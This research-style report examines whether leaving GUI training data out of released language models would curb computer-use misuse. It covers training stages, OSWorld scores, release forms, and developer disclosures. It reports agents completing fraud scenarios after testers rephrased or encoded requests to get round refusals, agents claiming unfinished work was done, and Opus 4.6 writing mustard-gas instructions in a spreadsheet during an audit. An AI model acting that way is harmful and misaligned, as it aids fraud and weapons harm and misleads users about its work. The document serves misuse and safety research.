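# Withholding GUI Training Data to Limit Misuse of Computer Use in Released Language Models

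## How language models learn to operate a graphical interface

Computer use is the ability of a language model to operate a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and fields that a person works with a mouse, keyboard or finger. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an early version in public beta in 2024, and its main competitors soon had their own. Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who run OpenAI's computer-use product, explained the commercial appeal in an October 2026 interview, published in Chinese as Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). They said that companies still depend on fifteen- or twenty-year-old programs that give an AI system no other way to connect, and that a model that can operate the screen can use all of them.

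A model that can fill in a purchase order can also fill in the sign-up form for a fake account, or try stolen card numbers at a checkout. To limit such misuse, a developer could leave GUI data out of the model's later training, so that the released model is bad at operating a computer. Whether that would help depends on what the data teaches, which in turn depends on what the model has to do at each step of a task.

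### One task, step by step

Suppose a user wants to change the delivery address on a shopping account. The model on its own only takes in text and images and puts out text. A surrounding program connects it to the computer, and the two together make up a computer-use agent. One round goes like this:

1. The program takes a screenshot of the account page and sends it to the model, along with the user's instruction and a list of permitted actions.
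2. The model writes a little reasoning. The page shows past orders, so the addresses are probably under "Account settings" at the upper left.
3. The model converts "the Account settings link" into a position on the image and puts out a line such as click(212, 148). This conversion is grounding.
4. The program moves the cursor to that position, presses the mouse button, and takes a new screenshot.

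Then the round repeats. The settings page lists two saved addresses, each with its own "Edit" button, and the model has to pick the right one. It clicks into the street field, selects the old text with a key combination and types the new street. It scrolls down and clicks "Save". The next screenshot shows an error in red text because the postcode does not match the town. A good agent corrects the postcode and saves again, but a poor one misses the error and reports success. The job takes perhaps a dozen rounds.

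*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open project for training computer-use agents, defines the process formally. A task is an instruction, I, followed by pairs of screens and actions, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩ through ⟨s_T, a_T⟩. A recorded sequence of this form is called a trajectory. The model learns P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), the probability of each possible next action given the instruction and everything seen and done so far. Twelve kinds of action are enough, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and declaring the task finished. Screenshots take up a lot of the model's input, so by default the project's agents keep only three of them and carry the earlier steps as short text.

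The agent sees nothing between one screenshot and the next. Anthropic compared this to a flipbook in *Developing a computer use model*, its announcement of the 2024 beta, and warned that the agent could miss short-lived notifications. Some agents also get a text list of the elements on the page. This makes grounding much easier, because the model can name an element instead of finding its coordinates.

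### Reading, pointing and planning

The address example requires three abilities. Understanding the screen means knowing, for example, that a greyed-out button is inactive or that the second saved address is the old one. Grounding means pointing at the right spot on the screen. Planning means choosing the next step, keeping track of the goal and its conditions, and catching mistakes. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, which matters for withholding GUI data because that data probably does not improve all three equally.

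*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the clearest separation of reading errors from pointing errors. It tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents could use only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and Terra and Opus 5.5 lost no points to browser actions. The agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway.

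Some benchmarks test only grounding. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model gets a screenshot of professional software and a description of one element, and must give a point on that element. The largest model from Wang and colleagues scored 60.8% in 2025. *GPT-6 Astra's Computer Use Skills*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor.

Long tasks go wrong in the planning. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark of hour-long computer tasks built by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, found that agents carried out individual actions well but dropped conditions the user had stated, missed messages that arrived halfway through, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Planning was also the slowest part in 2025, when *OSWorld-Human* found that agents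 spent 75% to 94% of their running time on planning and reflection, and the rest on finding coordinates and clicking.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) disputes that clicking is a solved problem, arguing that agents look competent because they avoid the interface. In one task from the XLANG benchmark, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by finding the internal address that takes reservations in the website's source code and sending the booking there directly. In another, it had to combine two images in a graphics program and wrote a Python script instead. Steelman Labs sells a model for fine mouse control, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its examples are specific and show that a score on that benchmark is not a pure measure of GUI skill. The later office test prevented agents from using code this way and the best models still scored 98%, which answers the objection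 for ordinary office pages but not for fast-moving interfaces. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and still counted misplaced clicks among the characteristic failures.

When Artificial Analysis gave the top models code tools in place of the browser, the models scored two or three points higher at a third to half of the cost. A model trained without GUI data could therefore still do some of the same work, harmless or harmful, wherever a website accepts requests from a script.

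### What each stage of training adds

Developers train a model in stages, and a different kind of GUI data enters at each.

**Pretraining** is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict text, and often images, from a very large general collection. This collection includes GUI material that nobody specifically sought out, in software manuals, help forums, the source code of web pages and the screenshots in tutorials. A model can learn from this material that delivery addresses are usually under account settings, but it gets much less practice at locating the link to them in a particular image.

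**Mid-training** continues in the same way on a large, specialised body of data. This stage is well suited to large numbers of grounding examples, which are screenshots with a label and position for every button and field. These are easy to make because a program can open a web page and read each element's position from the browser.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is the first stage of post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or agent. The model imitates worked examples, which for computer use are trajectories. Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, by having people work on their own computers while a recorder ran in the background. The recording of one task could contain thousands of tiny mouse movements, which the team merged into single actions. They also paired each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move, because otherwise the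 image would show the cursor already on the correct button and the model would learn to look for the cursor.

Fine-tuning a model directly on about 27,000 trajectories gave a score of only 4.4% on OSWorld, the standard benchmark of short computer tasks. The team's best model later reached 45.0% on the corrected version of the benchmark, after the team added written reasoning to every step and mixed in general text. That model was also much larger, so the gap can't be attributed to the reasoning alone. The gap does suggest that training an agent takes more than recorded clicks.

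**Reinforcement learning** uses tasks instead of recordings. The model attempts a task in a working copy of the software, a checker scores the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The GUI data at this stage consists of the software environments, the task descriptions and the checkers. Realistic tasks are hard to invent, and developers have gone to software companies for them. OpenAI reported in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) that it had turned a contract-management firm's workflows into tasks for training and evaluating its models.

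Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude generalised quickly after practice on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Training the model to count pixels accurately was critical, because mouse commands are given as distances across the screen. If a little practice helps this much, a developer who withholds most but not all GUI data may still end up with a fairly able agent. However, that version of Claude was modest by current standards, completing 14.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its kind and 70–75% for people.

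Published scores also hint that general ability doesn't by itself make a model good at computer use. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of these scores, lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7% in February 2026, when both were strong general models. Three months later, it lists a much smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, at 41.8%. The low scores may be due to the way the test was run, so they are weak evidence. Settling the question would require comparing two copies of one model, one trained with GUI data and one without.

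For now, the content of each training stage suggests that leaving GUI data out of post-training should hurt grounding most. It should hurt screen reading less, because models also learn to read images from charts, documents and photographs. It should hurt planning least, because models also learn to plan from programming and other long tasks.

### OSWorld and the current scores

The original OSWorld benchmark, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, gives an agent an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A script then inspects the machine to check whether the agent completed the task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 361 tasks in the benchmark and interprets a near-perfect score as competence at simple, realistic tasks on Linux. The median task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab published a corrected version in July 2025 with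 *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and most scores reported since then are for the corrected version.

Leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind. gentic.news lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 73.1%, about the human level.

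OSWorld-V2 (also called OSWorld 2.0) is the much harder successor to OSWorld. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, checking it against email and bank records, and reacting to a new message that arrives partway through. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires passing every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that misses one checkpoint in every task would score 0% on full completion and around 96% on the partial score, so a reported result is very hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

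When XLANG Lab introduced the benchmark, the best full-completion score was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Models have since scored much higher. As of early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page with 44.33%, but the table also lists it at 31.43% with the same effort setting. Steel.dev, a company that tracks these results, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so some tasks probably went unscored. For that model, the evidence supports only a rough range of 30% to 45%.

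Most published results for newer models come from their developers and use yet another version of OSWorld. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores cannot be compared with the 20.6%.

| Test | What the score counts | Closed model | Open-weight model |
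|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Tasks completed | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | Kimi K2.6: 73.1% |
| OSWorld-V2 | Tasks completed in full | Claude Opus 5: 44.3% or 31.4% | Kimi K2.6: 4.6% |
| OSWorld-V2 | Partial credit | Claude Opus 5: 77.7% or 68.3% | Kimi K2.6: 22.1% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Partial credit | Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3% | – |

Kimi K2.6 dates from April 2026, so the table makes open models look weaker than they are. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a newer Chinese model, completes 26.85% of OSWorld-V2 on the Snorkel AI table, more than the best model of any kind had managed when the benchmark came out. (The table does not mark which models are downloadable.)

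Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score about the same on OSWorld-Verified, at 73.1% and 72.5%, while on OSWorld-V2 Sonnet completes about ten tasks and Kimi five. Those numbers are small, but they are consistent with the view that short-range GUI control and long-range planning are separate abilities. The short tasks may be the better guide to misuse, because opening an account on a website is much closer to a two-minute task than to a 1.6-hour one. Open models have been good at two-minute tasks since the spring.

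Speed has also improved. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI estimated about 40 minutes per OSWorld-V2 task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Forms of release

What a developer can do about misuse depends on how it releases the model. There are four common forms:

- **Product.** The developer runs both the model and the surrounding program, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. It can check every action before it happens.
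- **API.** Customers write their own program and send screenshots to a model on the developer's servers. The developer no longer controls the clicking, but it still sees the requests and can cut a customer off.
- **Hosted fine-tuning.** A customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it for them. The customer could add GUI trajectories this way, though the developer can inspect them and never hands over the parameters.
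- **Open weights.** Anyone can download the parameters and run or retrain the model on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor the copies or recall them.

The strongest computer-use models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are available as products and through APIs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published their models together with the data and the recording tool.

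Withholding means deliberately leaving GUI data out of training so that the released model is weak at computer use. Gating means training the ability and then limiting who may use it, where, or for what. Anthropic already gates other abilities of Fable 5.2: its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and professionals can apply for wider access. A developer that offers a model through an API can choose either approach and switch later. Withholding then has the greater drawback, because honest customers lose the ability along with dishonest ones.

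A developer has far fewer options when releasing a model with open weights. A gate needs a server between the user and the model, and a downloaded model has none. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious tasks, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. If the model never learned the skill, there is no check to remove. Outsiders have to add the skill through further training, known as restoration, which takes data, computing power and expertise.

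## What developers disclose about GUI training data, and how to check it

No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it left GUI data out of a model's training to limit misuse, though such a statement could have gone unnoticed among the many documents developers publish. The closest statement is in *MolmoWeb* (2026), which announced a web agent that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, had not trained on logins or payments. That exclusion is much narrower than leaving out GUI data.

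A developer could also withhold the data without saying so. But the lack of a published computer-use score is not enough to show that a developer made a safety decision. Inkling, an open-weight model from July 2026, is a good case for testing that inference.

### Inkling's missing computer-use score

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that takes in text, images and audio, on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has 25 rows of test results, covering reasoning, coding, tool use, chat, charts, audio and safety, but none measures control of a GUI. BrowseComp, on which Inkling scored 77.1%, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, which a model can do by calling a search tool, without controlling a GUI.

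Thinking Machines Lab gives no reason for the omission. Two weeks later it published the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) for a smaller version. That card included half a dozen additional benchmarks, but again none for computer use, so the omission was probably not an oversight.

In its release post, Thinking Machines Lab listed the areas it covered in post-training: mathematics, agentic coding and tool use, audio, images, chat and safety. The list doesn't mention GUI control, although "images" and "tool use" are broad enough to include it. In a demonstration in the same post, Inkling built a web page with a job application form, then powered an assistant inside the page that could fill in the form from a saved profile at the user's request. The company did not explain whether the assistant worked from screenshots or from the page's code. In either case, it was advertising a model that fills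 in web forms, which suggests it was not trying to withhold that ability.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which covers Inkling, reveals little about GUI training data. The form has fields for the data's type, approximate size and source. Inkling's data included more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. Inkling was presumably trained on many examples of interfaces, since these collections are so large and come partly from the public web.

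No field in the form concerns GUI data, though. If the company had bought 50,000 recorded trajectories, the form would include them only in the entry for text and images from third parties. Practice environments for reinforcement learning are even harder to find. The company wrote in its release post that most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning in such environments, but the EU summary doesn't mention the environments.

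Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, which covers all its models, is vaguer still. In *Inkling*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in it and noted that the model card was much shorter than he expected from American labs. When a company discloses this little about any of its data, the lack of any mention of GUI data is hardly any evidence of whether it trained on such data.

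### Cost, priorities or safety

The cost of trajectories and practice software is one possible explanation, but I would not put much weight on it alone. Ai2 had crowdworkers record 36,000 tasks for its web agent, but a company that could pretrain a model on 45 trillion tokens could surely have afforded a modest collection.

Staff time was probably scarcer. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that collected launch-day posts, relays an account from John Schulman of Thinking Machines that pretraining began last winter and that, from mid-January, a small team built the coding, reasoning and agentic training on top. That left about six months for everything. Thinking Machines Lab also stated priorities other than computer use. It wrote that a major aim of the design was to support a system for live collaboration by voice and vision, and it presented Inkling as a base for customers to fine-tune.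 It acknowledged that stronger models existed. A team with those aims could easily have postponed computer use to a later version.

The evidence for a safety motive is weaker. According to the model card, the company filtered some data "to advance safety or other objectives", which could describe almost any exclusion. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI, however, was open about its reason. The safety section of Inkling's card covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, but not fake accounts or payment fraud. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning of Inkling, which could undo any withholding.

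The safety explanation is still possible, since a developer that withheld GUI data might keep quiet to avoid telling people what to add. But the company's priorities explain everything publicly known about Inkling without a secret safety policy. The company may also have trained on some GUI data and either never run the benchmark or left out a result it didn't like.

### Partial cases: MolmoWeb, UI-TARS-1.5 and Fuyu-8B

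Ai2 released the weights and training data for MolmoWeb, a small web agent with 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. In its announcement of 24 March 2026, Ai2 wrote that the model is "not trained on tasks that require logins or financial transactions", citing "safety and privacy concerns".

It is unclear whether Ai2 intended the exclusion to prevent criminal misuse. A crowdworker who records a login also records a username and perhaps a password, which is a privacy problem whatever the model later does. In the same announcement, Ai2 asks how to make payments safe and protect users' personal information, which suggests concern for the agent's own users. Ai2 also listed the exclusion among the model's limitations, all of which it described as areas for improvement, so the exclusion may well be temporary.

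The exclusion leaves most of the relevant skill in place. MolmoWeb still learned to find fields, type into them and click buttons, and logging in requires little else. Ai2 did not publish a score for logins or payments, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the missing tasks made. The public demonstration has firmer limits. It works only on approved websites and blocks typing into password and card fields, but Ai2 acknowledged that those blocks do not come with the downloaded model.

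A reader could easily miss the exclusion. Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B*, the model card on the download page, does not mention it, and neither does the discussion of limitations in the technical report, *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026).

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, made nearly the opposite choice with UI-TARS-1.5, a model it trained specifically to operate computers and phones. The project's description page, *UI TARS*, lists misuse among the model's limitations. It warns that UI-TARS-1.5 can get through authentication challenges such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and says that internal safety evaluations were under way. ByteDance released a model despite recognising this danger, which is directly relevant to fake accounts. The release post by ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, mentions neither CAPTCHAs nor misuse.

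According to ByteDance's *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, the public could download the version of UI-TARS-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, while the strongest version was available only through early research access. The downloadable model scored 27.5% on OSWorld and the restricted one 42.5%. ByteDance does not connect this restriction to misuse in the model card, and companies often keep their best model back for commercial reasons.

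Fuyu-8B is a small multimodal model from Adept, an early start-up in computer use. *Training for Computer Use*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Adept was promoting computer use in early 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's beta. Like any company whose business is computer use, Adept had a commercial reason to keep its best GUI training to itself, but its history is not evidence that it withheld anything for safety.

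### Checking a model from the outside

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer withheld GUI data should start by reading all of the developer's documents. MolmoWeb's exclusion is in the announcement but not the model card, so someone who read only the card would miss it. An EU summary can show whether a model learned from images and video, and whether the developer bought private data or used synthetic data. The developer could also volunteer an exclusion in the comments field, but an empty field does not mean that it excluded nothing or had no GUI data.

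The next thing to check is the developer's list of benchmarks. A missing computer-use score means more if the developer reports many other results, if comparable models have a score, and if the gap persists across releases. Inkling meets all three conditions. Even so, a missing score is only a reason to test the model, because the developer may not have trained the skill, may not have measured it, or may have left out a poor result.

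The outsider can then run a grounding test, which is fairly easy because it needs only labelled screenshots, not working software. Running Inkling's weights takes at least 600 GB of graphics memory, but several companies rent access to the model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports informal trials with audio clips, an infographic and exam questions photographed from a screen, but nothing on GUI control, so even a basic grounding result would be new.

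The test can give wrong results if it misreads the model's coordinates or uses images that are too small. MolmoWeb gives positions on a scale from 0 to 100, so on a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels, its answer (50, 50) means the centre, at pixel (640, 360). A test program that reads the answer as pixels would place it near the top left corner and mark a correct answer wrong. Thinking Machines Lab enlarged smaller images to as much as twice their length before its own vision tests, and a tester who skips this step may underrate the model.

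The choice of test matters even more. Gupta and colleagues report that OpenAI's early computer-use model scored 87.9% on ScreenSpot v2, but ByteDance Seed reports that it scored only 23.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro are much smaller. Someone who ran only ScreenSpot-Pro might have concluded that OpenAI had withheld GUI data from the model, even though OpenAI built it for computer use.

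That model was also a capable agent. Gupta and colleagues list it at 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, against 31.3% for the downloadable UI-TARS-1.5. A model with a low grounding score may therefore still be able to operate a browser. Agents that work from a text list of page elements don't need to point at the screen. Gupta and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash such a list, and it completed 85.6% of the tasks on WebVoyager, another web benchmark. MolmoWeb's larger version, working from screenshots, completed 78.2%. A tester should try both screenshots and element lists, because someone misusing the model could use either.

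A high grounding score also doesn't establish whether a model was trained on GUI data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision model, scored 89.3% on ScreenSpot v2, the same as Fara-7B, a model trained to be a web agent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pointing ability may carry over from other kinds of images, or its developer may have included GUI data.

The most informative check is a comparison with a model of similar general ability, run on the same computer tasks with the same surrounding program. Kimi K2.6 and its predecessor K2.5 are reasonable partners for Inkling. These are the results in Inkling's model card:

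| Benchmark | What it tests | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro | Exam questions with images | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| CharXiv | Questions about scientific charts | 78.1% | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.2% |

Kimi K2.5 is closer to Inkling in general ability. K2.6 is slightly stronger, but it has a published OSWorld-Verified score of 73.1%. If Inkling scored 20% under the same conditions, its slightly weaker general ability would probably not explain the gap. A lack of GUI training would be the more likely cause, especially if Inkling read the screens correctly but clicked in the wrong places. Only the developer could say whether that lack was due to limited time, limited data or concern about fraud.

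Partial withholding would be much harder to detect. Gupta and colleagues trained versions of MolmoWeb on 1%, 10% and 100% of an earlier form of their dataset. The models scored 44.5%, 63.2% and 68.5% on WebVoyager, and 11.7%, 20.4% and 21.9% on Online-Mind2Web. Leaving out nine-tenths of the data lowered the score by about five points on WebVoyager and less than two on Online-Mind2Web. An outsider comparing two companies' models could not tell a gap that small from ordinary variation. These models were small and started from one already trained to understand images, so larger models may behave differently.

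## Estimating the misuse that withholding would prevent

Withholding GUI data can only prevent misuse that depends on operating a graphical interface. It prevents little of that misuse if the people responsible have another tool that works about as well.

### Abuses that need a screen

Four kinds of abuse involve enough clicking and form-filling for computer use to matter:

| Abuse | What the agent does on the screen | What people can use instead |
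|---|---|---|
| Mass account creation | Fills in sign-up forms, confirms email addresses, gets past CAPTCHAs | Scripted bots and paid CAPTCHA solvers |
| Card testing | Enters stolen card numbers at a checkout to see which still work | Scripts that submit the payment form |
| Fake engagement | Likes, follows, plays and reviews from many accounts | Scripts, or people paid per click |
| Impersonating customers | Opens a support chat or password-reset page and poses as the account holder | A person who pastes in replies from a model |

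Much other abuse doesn't require using a GUI. A model without GUI training can write phishing emails, romance-scam messages, fake news articles and malware as well as a model with it.

The table also overstates how much the four abuses depend on GUI skill. Impersonating a customer is mostly conversation, and a person can open the chat window for the model. Opening a single account takes a person a couple of minutes, so an agent only helps someone who wants hundreds. That person could also ask a model to write a script that fills in the form. It would use almost no compute per account, while an agent has to process a screenshot for every click or two. But a script breaks when the site moves a button, and each new site needs its own script. Screen control probably adds most for someone who targets many different sites, or sites that change often.

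### How readily agents carry out abuse

The test that most closely matches these abuses is hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025). The company tried five agents on 20 scenarios, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers, guessing coupon codes and impersonating customers to support staff. Testers first asked in plain English. If the agent refused, they rephrased the request and then tried simple tricks such as encoding it.

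Excluding scenarios that did not apply, the five agents completed 81 of 89 cases, or 91%. Claude's computer-use tool and Manus each completed all 18 of their cases, ChatGPT Atlas completed 16 of 19, Perplexity Comet 15 of 18 and Gemini 14 of 16. hCaptcha counted only two refusals that held, both by Comet.

hCaptcha sells bot detection and ends its write-up by advertising it, so it gains from alarming results. It also published short tester notes instead of full records, and its categories overlap: Manus completed every case but also has four cases marked as blocked by a missing feature. One note describes a site that exposed 11 sensitive files, including a password database, which sounds more like a practice site for hackers than a real shop. Real shops limit repeated attempts and check payments for fraud. The 91% is therefore better evidence that the agents were willing to try than that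 the same attempts would work on a defended site.

hCaptcha observed that when agents failed, it was usually because they lacked a feature rather than because they refused. Atlas, for example, could not inject cookies or open the browser's developer tools. This is relevant to withholding because inability stopped some abuse that refusals did not. However, these agents were limited by missing software tools, not by models that had been made worse at clicking.

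Anthropic's own tests produced many more refusals. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox with both GUI and command-line tools, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran each task with and without extended reasoning, and Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of the time, or in all but about 26 of 224 runs. The tasks it refused included automatically liking videos and posting invented testimonials across review sites.

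Several things probably explain the gap between the two sets of results. hCaptcha tested earlier products, and some of its requests could plausibly have been innocent, such as resetting the password for a friend's email account. Anthropic also chose tasks that its own usage policy covers, and its training presumably covers them too.

The 88.34% GUI result looks better or worse depending on which coding test it is compared with. Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of malicious requests in one coding test. In another, which used the Claude Code programming tool, it refused only 83.2% until Anthropic added extra instructions, which raised the figure to 99.59%. The GUI and coding tests also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that safety training works less well on a screen.

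A small pilot in the same system card is more relevant. Anthropic uses an automated auditor, a model that invents scenarios and tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test. In the pilot, the auditor had a sandboxed desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas in an Excel spreadsheet, and in another case helped with the accounts of an apparent criminal gang. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its standard safety training is probably less effective in GUI settings. It gave examples but no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

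Neither example required much skill at using a GUI. The harm came from the text the model typed, which a person could have copied into a spreadsheet. Withholding GUI training data might still help in such cases, because someone whose agent can't use Excel has to go back to the chat window, where the model refuses more reliably. The benefit would be real for a model on the developer's servers but small for an open-weight model, since outsiders can train away its refusals and then ask for the text in chat.

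### OS-BLIND and the problem of short tasks

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results on open agents. Its benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 computer tasks built on OSWorld. It differs slightly from a test of openly harmful requests because every instruction looks harmless. The danger comes either from the environment, such as a fake login page, or from carrying out the task, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Each agent attempts each task three times, and the attack counts as successful if the agent does the harmful thing even once.

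Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0% of the tasks, and most open agents on more than 90%. The open agents never explicitly refused. Hugging Face's *SCOPE-SFT-9B*, the download page for a newer open model, lists OS-BLIND results next to OSWorld scores. The page reports the share of attacks each agent avoided, which the table below converts into the share that succeeded:

| Agent | Weights | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks that succeeded |
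|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 62.9% | 73.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Open | 56.7% | 97.7% |
| SCOPE-SFT-9B | Open | 49.7% | 33.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Open | 45.0% | 97.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Open | 28.9% | 98.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Open | 27.5% | 95.0% |

These figures do not measure deliberate misuse. In many of the tasks the user is the victim, as when an agent is fooled into typing its user's password into a fake page. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the success rate fell substantially. An agent that never refuses a harmless-looking request might still refuse to test stolen cards. *SEAM* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of hidden hazards, separates deliberate misuse from harm that occurs when an agent follows innocent instructions. It also avoids comparing absolute rates across benchmarks, because the kinds of harm differ.

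The table still suggests that an agent can take harmful actions even if it fails most ordinary tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes barely a quarter of ordinary OSWorld tasks, yet 95% of the attacks on it succeed. The harmful step is often short, such as submitting one form, and the agent gets three chances to take it. Abuse like card testing is also short and repetitive, and the person running it can tolerate many failures. If that comparison holds, a developer who halves a model's OSWorld score by leaving out GUI data might prevent much less than half of the abuse, and preventing more would require making the model very bad at using a computer.

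SCOPE-SFT-9B, whose training included examples of refusing, had a far lower attack rate than the other open agents and still completed about half of the OSWorld tasks. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce accidental harm without removing the model's ability to use a computer, but it would be less effective against someone who deliberately retrains the model.

### Real cases in threat reports

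If criminals were already using models to operate screens, developers' threat reports should contain examples. They contain very few.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a "fraud account factory" run by a Russian-speaking actor. Bots signed up for accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, using connections that made them look like home users. Commercial services solved the CAPTCHAs, and other software read the confirmation emails and handled identity checks. The actor had already automated mass account creation with older tools, and Anthropic does not mention a model reading the screen at any stage.

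Fake engagement operations worked similarly. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its operators used Claude Code to build the dashboards that ran them. In a fraudulent dating operation, personas powered by Claude produced roughly 2.36 million text messages in two weeks, but the operators hired gig workers for live video calls and social media follows. Following an account is one of the easiest GUI tasks, yet they paid people to do it, perhaps because the profile had to belong to a real person.

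Earlier cases also relied on text and code. Anthropic (2025) described a store for stolen cards, a romance-scam bot and a service selling synthetic identities. According to ASIS International, the card store's operator used Claude Code. OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for code to control the Chrome browser through its developer interface. This let the developer automate the browser without using a model to view pages. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 banned accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But Anthropic had banned those accounts specifically for cyber misuse, so the sample is a poor guide to fake accounts or payment fraud.

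The clearest exception is PromptSpy, Android malware that the security company ESET described on its site WeLiveSecurity in February 2026. PromptSpy needs to stay pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, and the way to do that varies between phones, so it sends a description of the current screen to Google's Gemini and gets back the taps and swipes to perform. According to WeLiveSecurity, this lets the malware adapt to nearly any device or layout, where a fixed script would fail. The Next Web's *When malware learns to think* notes that PromptSpy had not spread widely and may have been closer to a proof of concept.

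Withholding screenshots and click positions would also have been unlikely to stop PromptSpy. TechRadar reported that it sends the screen as XML, a text format that names the elements. Even a model that is bad at locating elements in screenshots could therefore do the task.

The scarcity of cases is only moderate evidence that the abuse is rare. Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones, which may exclude routine sign-up fraud. This fraud can also be hard to detect, because an agent opening its fiftieth account sends much the same screenshots as an agent helping a new customer. The gap in evidence is even larger for open-weight models, because only the user can see what a downloaded model does. Still, several of the published operations needed accounts in bulk and had access to capable models, but got the accounts some other way.

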